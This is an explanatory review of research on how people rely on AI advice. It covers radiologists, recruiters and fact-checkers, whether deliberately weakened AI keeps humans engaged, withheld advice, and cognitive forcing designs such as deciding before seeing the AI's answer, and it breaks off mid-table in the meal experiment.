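# Deciding before seeing the AI's advice: cognitive forcing and withheld advice as alternatives to a weaker AI

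## What problem are these designs meant to solve?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a program recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists work this way with software that reads scans, and recruiters with software that ranks applicants. The person is there partly to catch the program's mistakes, but can only do that if they still examine the case after seeing its answer. Researchers have tried several ways to encourage people to do so.

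Suppose a radiologist reads 100 mammograms with an AI adviser that is right on 95 of them. Reading each one carefully herself takes four minutes, and she would spot three of the AI's five mistakes. She then spends 400 minutes to correct three answers, which is more than two hours per correction. She will also sometimes overrule the AI when it was right, which reduces the gain. If the adviser were right on only 70 mammograms and she caught mistakes at the same rate, the same 400 minutes would correct 18 answers, or one every 22 minutes. So the better the adviser, the fewer mistakes she corrects per minute of checking. The resulting fall in a person's own effort is called effort crowd-out, and it can happen even when nobody is lazy.

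In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were more likely to override the AI's advice when money was at stake, and their accuracy improved as a result. Radiologists already have plenty at stake, but wrong advice can still mislead them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures don't show whether the radiologists looked less closely or looked closely but were still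 influenced by an answer they had already seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

There are two broad responses. One is to weaken the adviser: some economists have concluded that a less accurate or less precise AI can lead to better joint decisions, because people keep checking it. The other is to keep the AI as accurate as possible and change when and how its advice appears. The usual arrangement is an AI-first workflow, in which the advice is visible before or while the person forms a judgment. Four designs depart from it:

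- In a decide-first workflow, the radiologist records her own reading before she sees the AI's, and may then revise it.
- With a delay, she has the scan to herself for a set time before the advice appears.
- With advice on request, the AI's answer stays hidden until she asks for it.
- With uncertainty only, she sees how sure the AI is but not what it concluded.

A system can require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These are forms of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for a step that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts careful thought when someone is making a decision. A system can also use selective disclosure, a rule that sets how much of the AI's assessment the person sees in each case.

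### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments on these questions use the judge-advisor procedure, which researchers trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The person (the judge) gives a first answer, receives advice, and gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes a typical example. Participants read a short profile of someone living in the United States around 1994, including details such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. They predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and must pick out the details the AI highlighted, to show that they read the explanation. Finally, they make a second prediction and rate their confidence again.

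When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person's estimate moved toward the advice. This measure, called the weight of advice, is the final estimate minus the first, divided by the advice minus the first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice makes it possible to tell whether they changed it afterwards. Suppose that a radiologist sees from the start that the AI labels a scan benign, and she writes "benign". She may have taken the advice or reached the same view by herself, and the record looks identical either way. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, describe this as a basic ambiguity of AI-first trials, which show agreement with the AI but not reliance on it. If she had answered before seeing the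 label, the record would show any change from "malignant" to "benign". The radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used first answers to compare the same people's accuracy before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on the images that the AI had read correctly and fell by 4.8 points on those it had read wrongly. For students the fall was 9.6 points.

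A decide-first trial can't show whether a person relied on the AI when their first answer already matched the advice, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. An AI-first trial can still provide estimates of reliance if it includes some unaided work. Tejeda and colleagues had 60 participants sort noisy images into 16 categories, in alternating blocks with and without AI help. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty from the unaided blocks, and from those how the person would probably have answered alone. The resulting estimates of reliance resembled the switching the team observed directly in a separate decide-first experiment with 75 participants. However, the model only infers what people would have answered alone, while a decide-first trial records it.

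The judge-advisor procedure is itself a decide-first workflow. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. So much of the laboratory evidence on overreliance comes from people who had already committed to an answer, whereas many real applications show the AI's answer immediately because that is simpler and faster. To test whether answering first helps, an experiment also needs a group that sees the AI's answer first, so that the two groups' final answers can be compared.

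### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

Underreliance is rejecting the AI's advice when it is right, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. Following right advice gives a correct final answer, and so does rejecting wrong advice if the question has only two possible answers. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

Studies differ in which cases they count as overreliance, so two papers that both report a drop may have measured different things. Ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis count every final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the person's first answer was the same mistake. Another ten use a stricter scheme, limited to cases where the first answer conflicted with the advice. In that scheme, overreliance means giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice, and underreliance means keeping a wrong first answer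 despite correct advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection to the usual definition, which judges reliance by how each case turned out. If the radiologist cannot tell which five of the AI's answers are wrong, and her own readings are right less than 95% of the time, her best policy is to follow the AI every time, but this will still produce five cases of "overreliance". The paper instead measures how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compares that with how often a perfectly rational person with the same information would. This separates two failings: siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and siding with it on the wrong cases. The distinction matters for judging any of the four designs, because overreliance will fall whether a design helps people recognise bad advice or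 merely makes them more stubborn.

A fall in overreliance can mean little, as the example of the radiologist's 100 mammograms shows. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the radiologist decides only whether to call each patient back for more tests, and has "followed" the advice if the final answer matches it.

| Outcome | AI-first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (correct) | 93 | 91 |
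| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct) | 1 | 3 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **94** | **94** |

Deciding first has halved overreliance, from four of the five wrong suggestions to two. A paper that reported only this number would make the design look successful. But the radiologist now also rejects good advice slightly more often, and because good advice is so common, the two extra rejections cancel the whole gain. In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, joint accuracy rises only if the overreliance rate falls by more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the rise in the underreliance rate. That ratio is 19 to 1 for an adviser that is right 95% of the time and a bit over 2 to 1 for one that is right 70% of the time. Both columns are also below the 95 that automation would have scored, where automation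 means that the AI's answer stands with no human judgment on the case.

Joint accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless call-back as one error each, so two sets of decisions with the same number of errors could have very different consequences for patients.

The trade-off in the table also appears in real experiments. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), showing people a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation generally reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. Which error is the bigger problem to begin with depends on the setting. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed far too much wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the reverse across ten datasets, with tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time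 but accepted its correct advice only 34% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, there were about 21 conflicts in which the AI was correct and 13 in which it was wrong. This works out to about 14 errors of underreliance and 3 of overreliance, so a general push towards scepticism would have made these people less accurate.

The advisers in these experiments are often wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba set theirs to 70% accuracy, and the AI systems in the ten datasets were right 77% of the time overall. Less accurate advisers are practical for experiments because one that is right 95% of the time makes a single mistake in 20 trials, which is too few to learn much from. But this leaves the least evidence about highly accurate advisers, which people have the best reason to stop checking.

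### Why engagement is a separate goal

Engagement is the person's own work on a case. Researchers measure it by the time she spends, the information she opens, her accuracy without help, or the errors she catches. Joint accuracy can be high when engagement is low, and more engagement can reduce it. A radiologist who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, though she is barely engaged, while a colleague who studies each scan at length may reject good advice.

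In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model an ideal reasoner, a doctor who sees the AI's advice, decides how much further information to pay for, and then acts. She weighs the quality of her decision against the cost of the information, but the analysis measures only the quality. If there are just two possibilities, such as disease or no disease, advice never lowers the average quality of her decisions, however much testing she skips because of it, but with three possibilities it can. In their example, a patient probably has a condition that makes the treatment harmful (60%), but may be at low risk and benefit slightly (30%), or be severely ill and benefit a lot (10%). Without AI, the doctor pays for some diagnostic information before she chooses. Some kinds of advice make her confident enough to skip this step, even though the information would have improved her decision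 more than the advice did.

The two-possibility result supports the case for accurate advice, because it means that a drop in effort is not by itself evidence of worse decisions. But it assumes that the doctor knows exactly how reliable the AI is, and the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, did not know this.

A hospital might want its radiologists to stay engaged even where accuracy holds up. Catching one more of the AI's rare errors in 100 scans raises joint accuracy by only one percentage point, but that error may be a missed tumour. An AI that is right 95% of the time this year may also do worse after the hospital buys new scanners, and the staff are unlikely to notice if they have stopped reading the scans.

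Another problem is the loss of skill. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from dependence, a long-run habit of substituting the system's judgment for one's own. Either can occur without the other. A radiologist who accepted only correct answers from an AI for years would never have overrelied on it, but could still lose the ability to read a mammogram unaided. Whether such a loss is bad depends on the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people use them for reasoning and judgment in general and they are not reliably correct across that range.

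The remaining reason is responsibility, which is why many institutions involve a person at all. As Berger and colleagues point out, the law can hold a human expert accountable in a way it cannot hold an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. A radiologist who signs a reading she never made is formally accountable, but if the patient asks why the tumour was missed, she has no reasoning of her own to give.

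## Does a weaker AI keep people engaged, and what does it cost?

A weakened AI is one deliberately made less accurate or less precise than it could be. The argument for using one is that people will keep checking it. Any design that keeps the AI at full accuracy has to do at least as well as a weakened AI.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) formalize the argument in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer wants to find the best of several projects. An AI finds it with probability *E*, at no cost. A worker can also find it, but only through effort, which she dislikes. If the AI decides whenever it finds the best project, her effort matters only when it fails, so she works less as *E* rises. In their simplest example, her chance of success is 1 − *E*. Suppose that she and the employer want the same thing. Without an AI, she always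 finds the best project. With an AI that succeeds half the time, she also succeeds half the time, and between them they find it only 75% of the time. The employer would do better with no AI or a perfect one. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may want a less reliable AI than is technically possible if the worker's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality and her interests are close enough to the employer's. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), a plain-language account of the paper, describes an AI that errs often enough to "keep human coworkers on their toes".

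### A model in which better advice can produce worse decisions

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* applies the same idea to a recruiter's single judgment of whether a candidate is good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, with precision *a*. Scores have density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ for good candidates and *a*·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹ for bad ones. When *a* is 1, the scores are pure noise. As *a* grows, good candidates cluster near 1 and bad ones near 0. The recruiter can use the score at no cost or learn the truth at a fixed cost *C*. She gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

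If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good:

*P* = *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

Suppose that *C* is 0.2. Learning the truth leaves the recruiter with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whatever the score was. Going by the score is worth the probability that it points the right way. So she investigates only when the score leaves her less than 80% sure. When *a* is 2, the formula reduces to *P* = *s*, and she investigates everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of candidates. She accepts the AI's verdict on the other 40%. A tenth of those verdicts are wrong, so 4% of her decisions are wrong and joint accuracy is 96%. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives this:

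| Precision *a* | AI alone is right | She investigates | Joint accuracy | Her payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy falls to a low of about 95.6%, when the AI alone is right 80% of the time, and then rises. Up to that point, each improvement leads the recruiter to skip so many investigations that she lets through more errors. Beyond it, the AI makes so few errors that skipping investigations does little harm.

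The possible gain from weakening the AI is small even here. Replacing the 88%-accurate AI with the 65%-accurate one would raise joint accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and the recruiter would investigate 90% of candidates instead of 26%. Replacing the 97%-accurate AI with the 65%-accurate one would lower joint accuracy by 0.2 points. The recruiter would be worse off in both cases, because the effort she saves with each improvement in the AI outweighs her losses from any added mistakes.

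The result also depends on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth, which is why a useless AI gives perfect decisions. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort is imperfect, the curve becomes J-shaped, with joint accuracy lower for a useless AI than for a perfect one. If the recruiter's own investigation gives the right answer 90% of the time and nothing else changes, joint accuracy for the five advisers is 90%, 86.7%, 87%, 92.2% and 97.9%. Any downgrade from the 88% adviser, including removing it, now lowers joint accuracy, so weakening the AI makes sense only if people are very good at the task when they try.

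### What happened when recruiters got a worse adviser

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through an online freelance platform to screen 44 resumes each for a software engineering job. He paid them their usual rate, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He asked them to judge only mathematical ability. He could mark their answers because he had built the resumes from an OECD survey that tested people's numeracy. Recruiters clicked buttons to open each part of a resume, so he could measure how much they looked at as well as how long they took.

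He randomly gave each recruiter no AI or one of three advisers: one that was near-perfect, one that was right about 85% of the time, and one about 75%. The two imperfect advisers came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematical ability. The recruiters screened four resumes alone and eight with their adviser, if they had one, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the next 32 resumes, which they judged without feedback.

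Dell'Acqua truthfully told the recruiters that their AI adviser was more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% accurate. Those with an imperfect adviser were also told that its mistakes had come on close calls. The experiment therefore tested an openly weaker AI, and it can't show what would happen if an employer kept the weakness secret. The instructions also described the 85% adviser as having performed "very well" and the 75% adviser as having performed "well", so the praise varied along with the stated accuracy.

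The table shows averages adjusted for recruiters' backgrounds. Confidence raises the score out of 10 for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per resume | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per resume | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

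The clearest effect was on time. Recruiters with the 75% adviser spent about 11 seconds (60%) longer on each resume than those with the 85% adviser. It is unclear whether they also opened more information, because the difference was only half a click and could easily be chance (p = 0.29). They also took ten seconds longer than recruiters with no AI. This doesn't fit the model, in which someone without advice investigates the most. Perhaps they spent part of the extra time working out what to make of doubtful advice.

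The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters made one percentage point more correct decisions with the 75% adviser than with the 85% adviser, and a gap that size would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.5). The paper's headline claim, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, depends on the score that includes confidence, where the gap was 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. That gap was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

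Neither group did well compared with automation. The 85% adviser alone would have scored more than ten points higher than the recruiters who used it. Even when recruiters knew that their adviser was right more than 99% of the time, they followed it only about 85% of the time. "Falling asleep at the wheel" doesn't describe this behaviour well, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation without checking would have scored higher. The recruiters with the 85% adviser spent little time on each resume but still overruled a lot of good advice.

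The benefit of a weaker AI depended on the recruiter's experience. Among the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience in the field, the 75% adviser raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points over no AI, and the 85% adviser raised it by 1.0. Among the rest, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more willing to depart from advice, which helped them with a poor adviser and hurt them with a near-perfect one. The less experienced group had only about 49 people spread over four conditions, so these figures are rough. If the pattern is real, a hospital that weakened its AI for everyone would give its trainees worse advice that they couldn't correct.

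A weaker AI makes more mistakes, so its users have to catch more of them to do as well overall. If the radiologist whose adviser is right on 95 of 100 mammograms never checks it, five readings are wrong. If the hospital replaces it with one that is right on 70, she must catch 25 of its 30 mistakes, and wrongly overrule none of its correct answers, to get back to five. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, though they had reason to trust the system. Lowering an AI's accuracy from 85% to 75% is a much smaller step, and the recruiters' extra time roughly made up for it.

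Dell'Acqua also suggests alternatives to lowering the AI's quality. Organisations might build AI tailored to keep people attentive, make the task more engaging, or offer stronger incentives, since some payment schemes may restore effort.

### Why blurring the advice didn't help fact-checkers

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access. Participants saw its estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the team had calibrated so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

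The analysis rests on a single curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x*. The team estimated it from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI was completely unsure (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. People did better as the AI became surer in either direction.

The curve is convex, meaning it sags below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. Blurring advice means showing one average figure for a group of cases instead of a separate figure for each. Suppose the AI rates half of a batch of statements at 0.5 and half at 0.9, and a blurred version shows 0.7 for all of them. People's accuracy with the blurred version is the height of the curve at 0.7. With the separate figures, it is the average of the heights at 0.5 and 0.9, which is the midpoint of the straight line between those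 two points. The curve sags below that line, so blurring lowers accuracy. The team's estimated curve predicts that people will be right 67.3% of the time if they know only that 65% of all the statements are true, and 73.2% of the time if the AI sorts the statements into three groups and shows the average for each (24%, 57% or 81%).

Dell'Acqua's model implies a curve with a different shape. With *C* at 0.2, the recruiter investigates whenever *x* is between 0.2 and 0.8, so *V* is 100% throughout that range. It drops to 80% at the edges, where she stops investigating, and rises back to 100% as *x* approaches 0 or 1. Blurring can help a lot here. If the AI puts two candidates at 0.1 and 0.9, the recruiter accepts both predictions and is right 90% of the time. If she saw 0.5 for both, she would investigate both and always be right. Whether a less precise AI helps therefore depends on the shape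 of this curve. An organisation could measure the curve for its own staff before making its AI less precise.

The fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it was sure were true than on those where it was completely unsure. The team also estimated how often people would have been right from their own information alone. Showing the AI's assessments lowered that accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. The AI therefore crowded out effort, but mostly effort that would not have changed the answer.

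The team then used the curve to predict how well people would do under five disclosure policies. They tested the predictions on new participants, who judged eight statements under each policy. Two of the policies automated the cases where the AI was confident, roughly those where its probability was below a third or above two-thirds.

| What people saw | Who decided | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
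|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability | People decided every case | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| One of three probability levels | People decided every case | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No AI assessment | People decided every case | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| The AI's probability | AI decided confident cases | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| No AI assessment | AI decided confident cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |

The 73.5% in the top row is the accuracy of the original participants, who worked under that policy. The prediction was least accurate for people who saw no assessment. They did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them.

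Hiding the AI's assessment from people who decided every case raised the time they spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 48, and the share of statements on which they consulted an outside source from 63% to 69%, but it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Reducing the advice to three levels didn't lower accuracy, but it didn't make people work harder either, as time per statement changed by a tenth of a second. The most accurate policy cut human effort by more than half, because people never saw the cases where the AI was confident. None of these policies increased both effort and accuracy, though they are only a few of the possible rules for withholding advice.

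People who saw every probability were right slightly less often than the AI alone, which scored 73.3%. Agarwal and colleagues traced this mainly to overconfidence. Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's figure but too much to their own information. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their slight neglect of the AI. A less precise AI does not reduce this overconfidence, and it gives people less useful information to offset their mistakes.

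In August 2026 the team added an estimate for a stronger AI. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements with web search, and combined its probabilities with the curve they had measured in 2024. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The team inspected 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 of those statements had a wrong or ambiguous label. If people saw the model's probability and decided every case, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, up from 74.1% with GPT-4o on the same statements. The best policy would leave 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5%, and would reach 86.7% accuracy, 0.3 points above the model alone.

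On these estimates, a better AI improves people's decisions by about nine points, so deliberately giving them a worse one would be a mistake. But the estimate assumes people respond to a figure of 95% the same way whether they see such figures rarely or for most of the day. Someone who has just seen 50 confident, correct answers may check the next one less carefully than the 2024 participants did. Those participants were also amateurs with little at stake, and the recruiters' results suggest experienced people may respond differently.

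### When better advice can harm a careful reasoner

Chen and colleagues find that advice never does harm on average when a decision has just two possibilities. This seems to contradict Dell'Acqua's model, which also has two possibilities, but the models make different assumptions about the effort of getting information. Dell'Acqua's recruiter needs a fixed amount of effort to learn the whole truth, however sure she already is. The doctor in Chen and colleagues' model can gather as much or as little information as she likes, and her effort depends on how much it reduces her uncertainty, so she needs little effort to settle a question that is nearly settled.

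Under these prices, an ideal reasoner has fixed stopping points. Suppose the doctor does best to keep testing until she is 90% sure one way or the other. Without AI, she might start at 50% and stop at 90%. If the AI's advice makes her 85% sure that the patient has the disease, the remaining testing costs little, so she still tests until she reaches a stopping point. If the advice makes her 97% sure, she stops at once and is better informed than she would have been without it. She never ends up less than 90% sure. With a flat fee of 0.2 for certainty, she would pay if she started at 50%, but at 85% she accepts the AI's answer and is wrong 15% of the time.

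The kind of cost depends on the task. A biopsy costs about the same whatever the doctor believed beforehand, so it resembles the flat fee. Looking at a scan for another minute is closer to gathering information by degrees. The case for a weaker AI is therefore stronger when checking is all or nothing.

When there are three possibilities, advice can do harm even under the more flexible prices. Suppose that, in the earlier treatment example, the AI flags every patient who would benefit a lot from treatment but can't distinguish those who would benefit slightly from those who would be harmed. The doctor treats everyone it flags. For the other patients, the odds are two to one that treatment would do harm, and further tests no longer seem worth their price, so she treats none of them and misses patients she would have found by testing. The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, although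 she is better off because she no longer pays for tests.

Either a weaker AI or a better one can solve this problem. Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice is possible, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions first get worse and then get better. In this example, an AI that could also identify the patients who would benefit slightly would leave nothing for the doctor to miss.

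Advice also does harm under fewer conditions when the task is to put each case into the right category. Using a standard measure of how much effort attention takes, the paper proves that advice never lowers decision quality if every correct answer is worth the same, however many categories there are. If correct answers differ in value, advice can lower decision quality only when there are at least four categories. In the paper's example, a triage nurse has three urgent categories and one routine one, and the AI's advice draws some of her attention towards the routine category, which lowers the quality of her decisions by 0.6%.

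### The argument for imprecise AI across a whole society

Another argument for weaker AI holds even if stronger AI makes nobody's decisions worse today. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the idea that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. She does the work for her patient and doesn't consider the benefit to everyone else. If an AI gives her the answer for this patient, she no longer needs to do that work, and the profession loses her contribution.

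In the model, this loss can reinforce itself. With less general knowledge, effort on a particular case achieves less, so people make less effort. If effort falls by more than 4% for each 1% fall in its return, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. The AI's advice about particular cases then becomes useless, because nobody can apply it. If effort is less responsive, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it. Welfare is generally highest at some intermediate level of accuracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider regulation that would make AI recommendations less precise. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the policy as a temporary moratorium on such AI to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

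Nobody has shown that effort is anywhere near this responsive. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper doesn't estimate how responsive effort is, although its result depends on it. They do find partial support for the mechanism. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats, or spent the time they saved on harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi also call the proposed cap politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool what they know, which always raises welfare in the original model.

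In this argument, the AI's accuracy matters only because it reduces people's effort. Acemoglu and colleagues note that effort responds less to accuracy where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical training does. Requiring doctors to reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's might also set such a minimum, without making the AI worse.

### Should users know that their AI is weaker than it could be?

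In Dell'Acqua's model, people make better decisions if they underestimate the AI, so lying about a good AI works better than honestly providing a mediocre one. If the recruiter believes that the 97%-accurate adviser is right only 75% of the time, she investigates 33% of candidates instead of 6%, and joint accuracy rises from 98.8% to 99.97%.

The result again assumes that people who investigate are always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this excludes cases where an overconfident person overrules an AI that is right, and the recruiters in his own study often rejected advice from a near-perfect AI. The lie might also stop working over time. Agarwal and colleagues considered the opposite approach, exaggerating the AI's probabilities because people tend to underuse them, and warn that the benefit may fade as people learn that the figures are wrong. Radiologists could likewise discover an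 understatement when they eventually find out which patients had cancer.

An employer can make advice less precise without saying anything false. When fact-checkers saw "81%" for a whole group of statements, about 81% of that group were true. But to turn an adviser that is 95% accurate into one that is 70% accurate, a hospital would have to deliberately let it mislabel 25 of every 100 mammograms, all of which the original would have read correctly. Radiologists who were told about this would reasonably ask for the original, and keeping it from them would deceive the people the hospital holds responsible for the result. A patient whose tumour was on one of those 25 scans could say that the hospital chose not to use software that would have found it. Under a decide-first workflow, the radiologist would still have seen the correct reading before she signed the report.

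## What is cognitive forcing, and does it stop people from following wrong advice?

Cognitive forcing began as a way to prevent wrong diagnoses. A doctor who sees a wheezing, breathless patient may diagnose asthma within seconds and stop looking for anything else. If the patient has something rarer, a general warning to be careful won't help much, because the doctor believes she has already solved the case. In 2003 Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, proposed prompts that interrupt such automatic reasoning at predefined points. The review *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* applies his idea to asthma. If the patient doesn't improve on treatment, the doctor should take a "diagnostic time-out" and ask whether the diagnosis is right before adding another drug.

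Doctors can also use a checklist. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes one that Graber and colleagues published in 2014. Its ten questions help doctors notice when they are at high risk of a mistake. Another technique is to name an alternative diagnosis and rule it out. This should help because the diagnoses a doctor has in mind determine which questions she asks and how she interprets the answers. According to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, doctors are less likely to detect a condition if they consider it late or not at all, even when evidence for it comes in.

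The usual explanation for these techniques is that people think in two ways. "System 1" is fast, automatic and based on familiar patterns, while "System 2" is slow, effortful and analytical. System 1 is right most of the time and makes up much of an expert's skill. On this account, most diagnostic errors begin in System 1, and a forcing step makes people use System 2, which can help them catch those errors. However, a pause can't help a doctor who has never learned about the disease, and *Diagnostic Errors* notes that researchers disagree about how many errors come from missing knowledge.

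The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer errors on written cases after training to counter their biases. But in another study, training medical students to use cognitive forcing didn't reduce their errors on computer-based cases. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* calls pauses at critical moments promising, but says no controlled trial has shown that they improve diagnosis.

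Training leaves it to doctors to remember the technique and use it on a busy day. Software can make the step compulsory.

### How forcing should work with AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argue that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general rule, such as "this system is usually right", which they apply to every case. Explaining the AI's answers, which many designers had hoped would help people catch its mistakes, works only if people read the explanations critically. Some evidence suggests that people instead take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

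Buçinca and colleagues chose three forcing designs, each of which should prompt people to think in a different way:

- **Answering first** gives people a view of their own before the advice arrives. If the AI disagrees with them, they may be curious about the reason and read its explanation more closely.
- **A forced wait** gives people time to guess the answer. They can then check whether the AI's explanation supports their guess.
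- **Advice on request** is the lightest of the three. People who choose to ask for advice should pay more attention to it. They also avoid unsolicited advice, which can provoke resistance when it contradicts what they already think.

### The meal experiment

The team tested these designs on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, and the substitute from a second list of about ten. The team excluded 49 other people who kept removing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

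The AI was simulated, so the team could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was already low in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, along with four possible substitutes and figures for their carbohydrates and flavour. Participants could therefore catch a mistake by noticing that an ingredient on the plate, such as rice, was missing from the list.

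There were six conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the photo and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation, immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| Answer first | The AI's suggestion and explanation after a first answer, which they could then change |
| Wait | "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and explanation |
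| On request | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |

Each participant worked under two conditions, assigned at random from the six above and three exploratory designs whose results the team didn't report. Each condition had 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong about three of them. The main analysis combines the three forcing designs and compares them with the two ordinary designs, which showed explained advice immediately. In the table, the no-AI figures for "AI wrong" show how well people did on the same meals without advice.

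| | No AI | Ordinary explained advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
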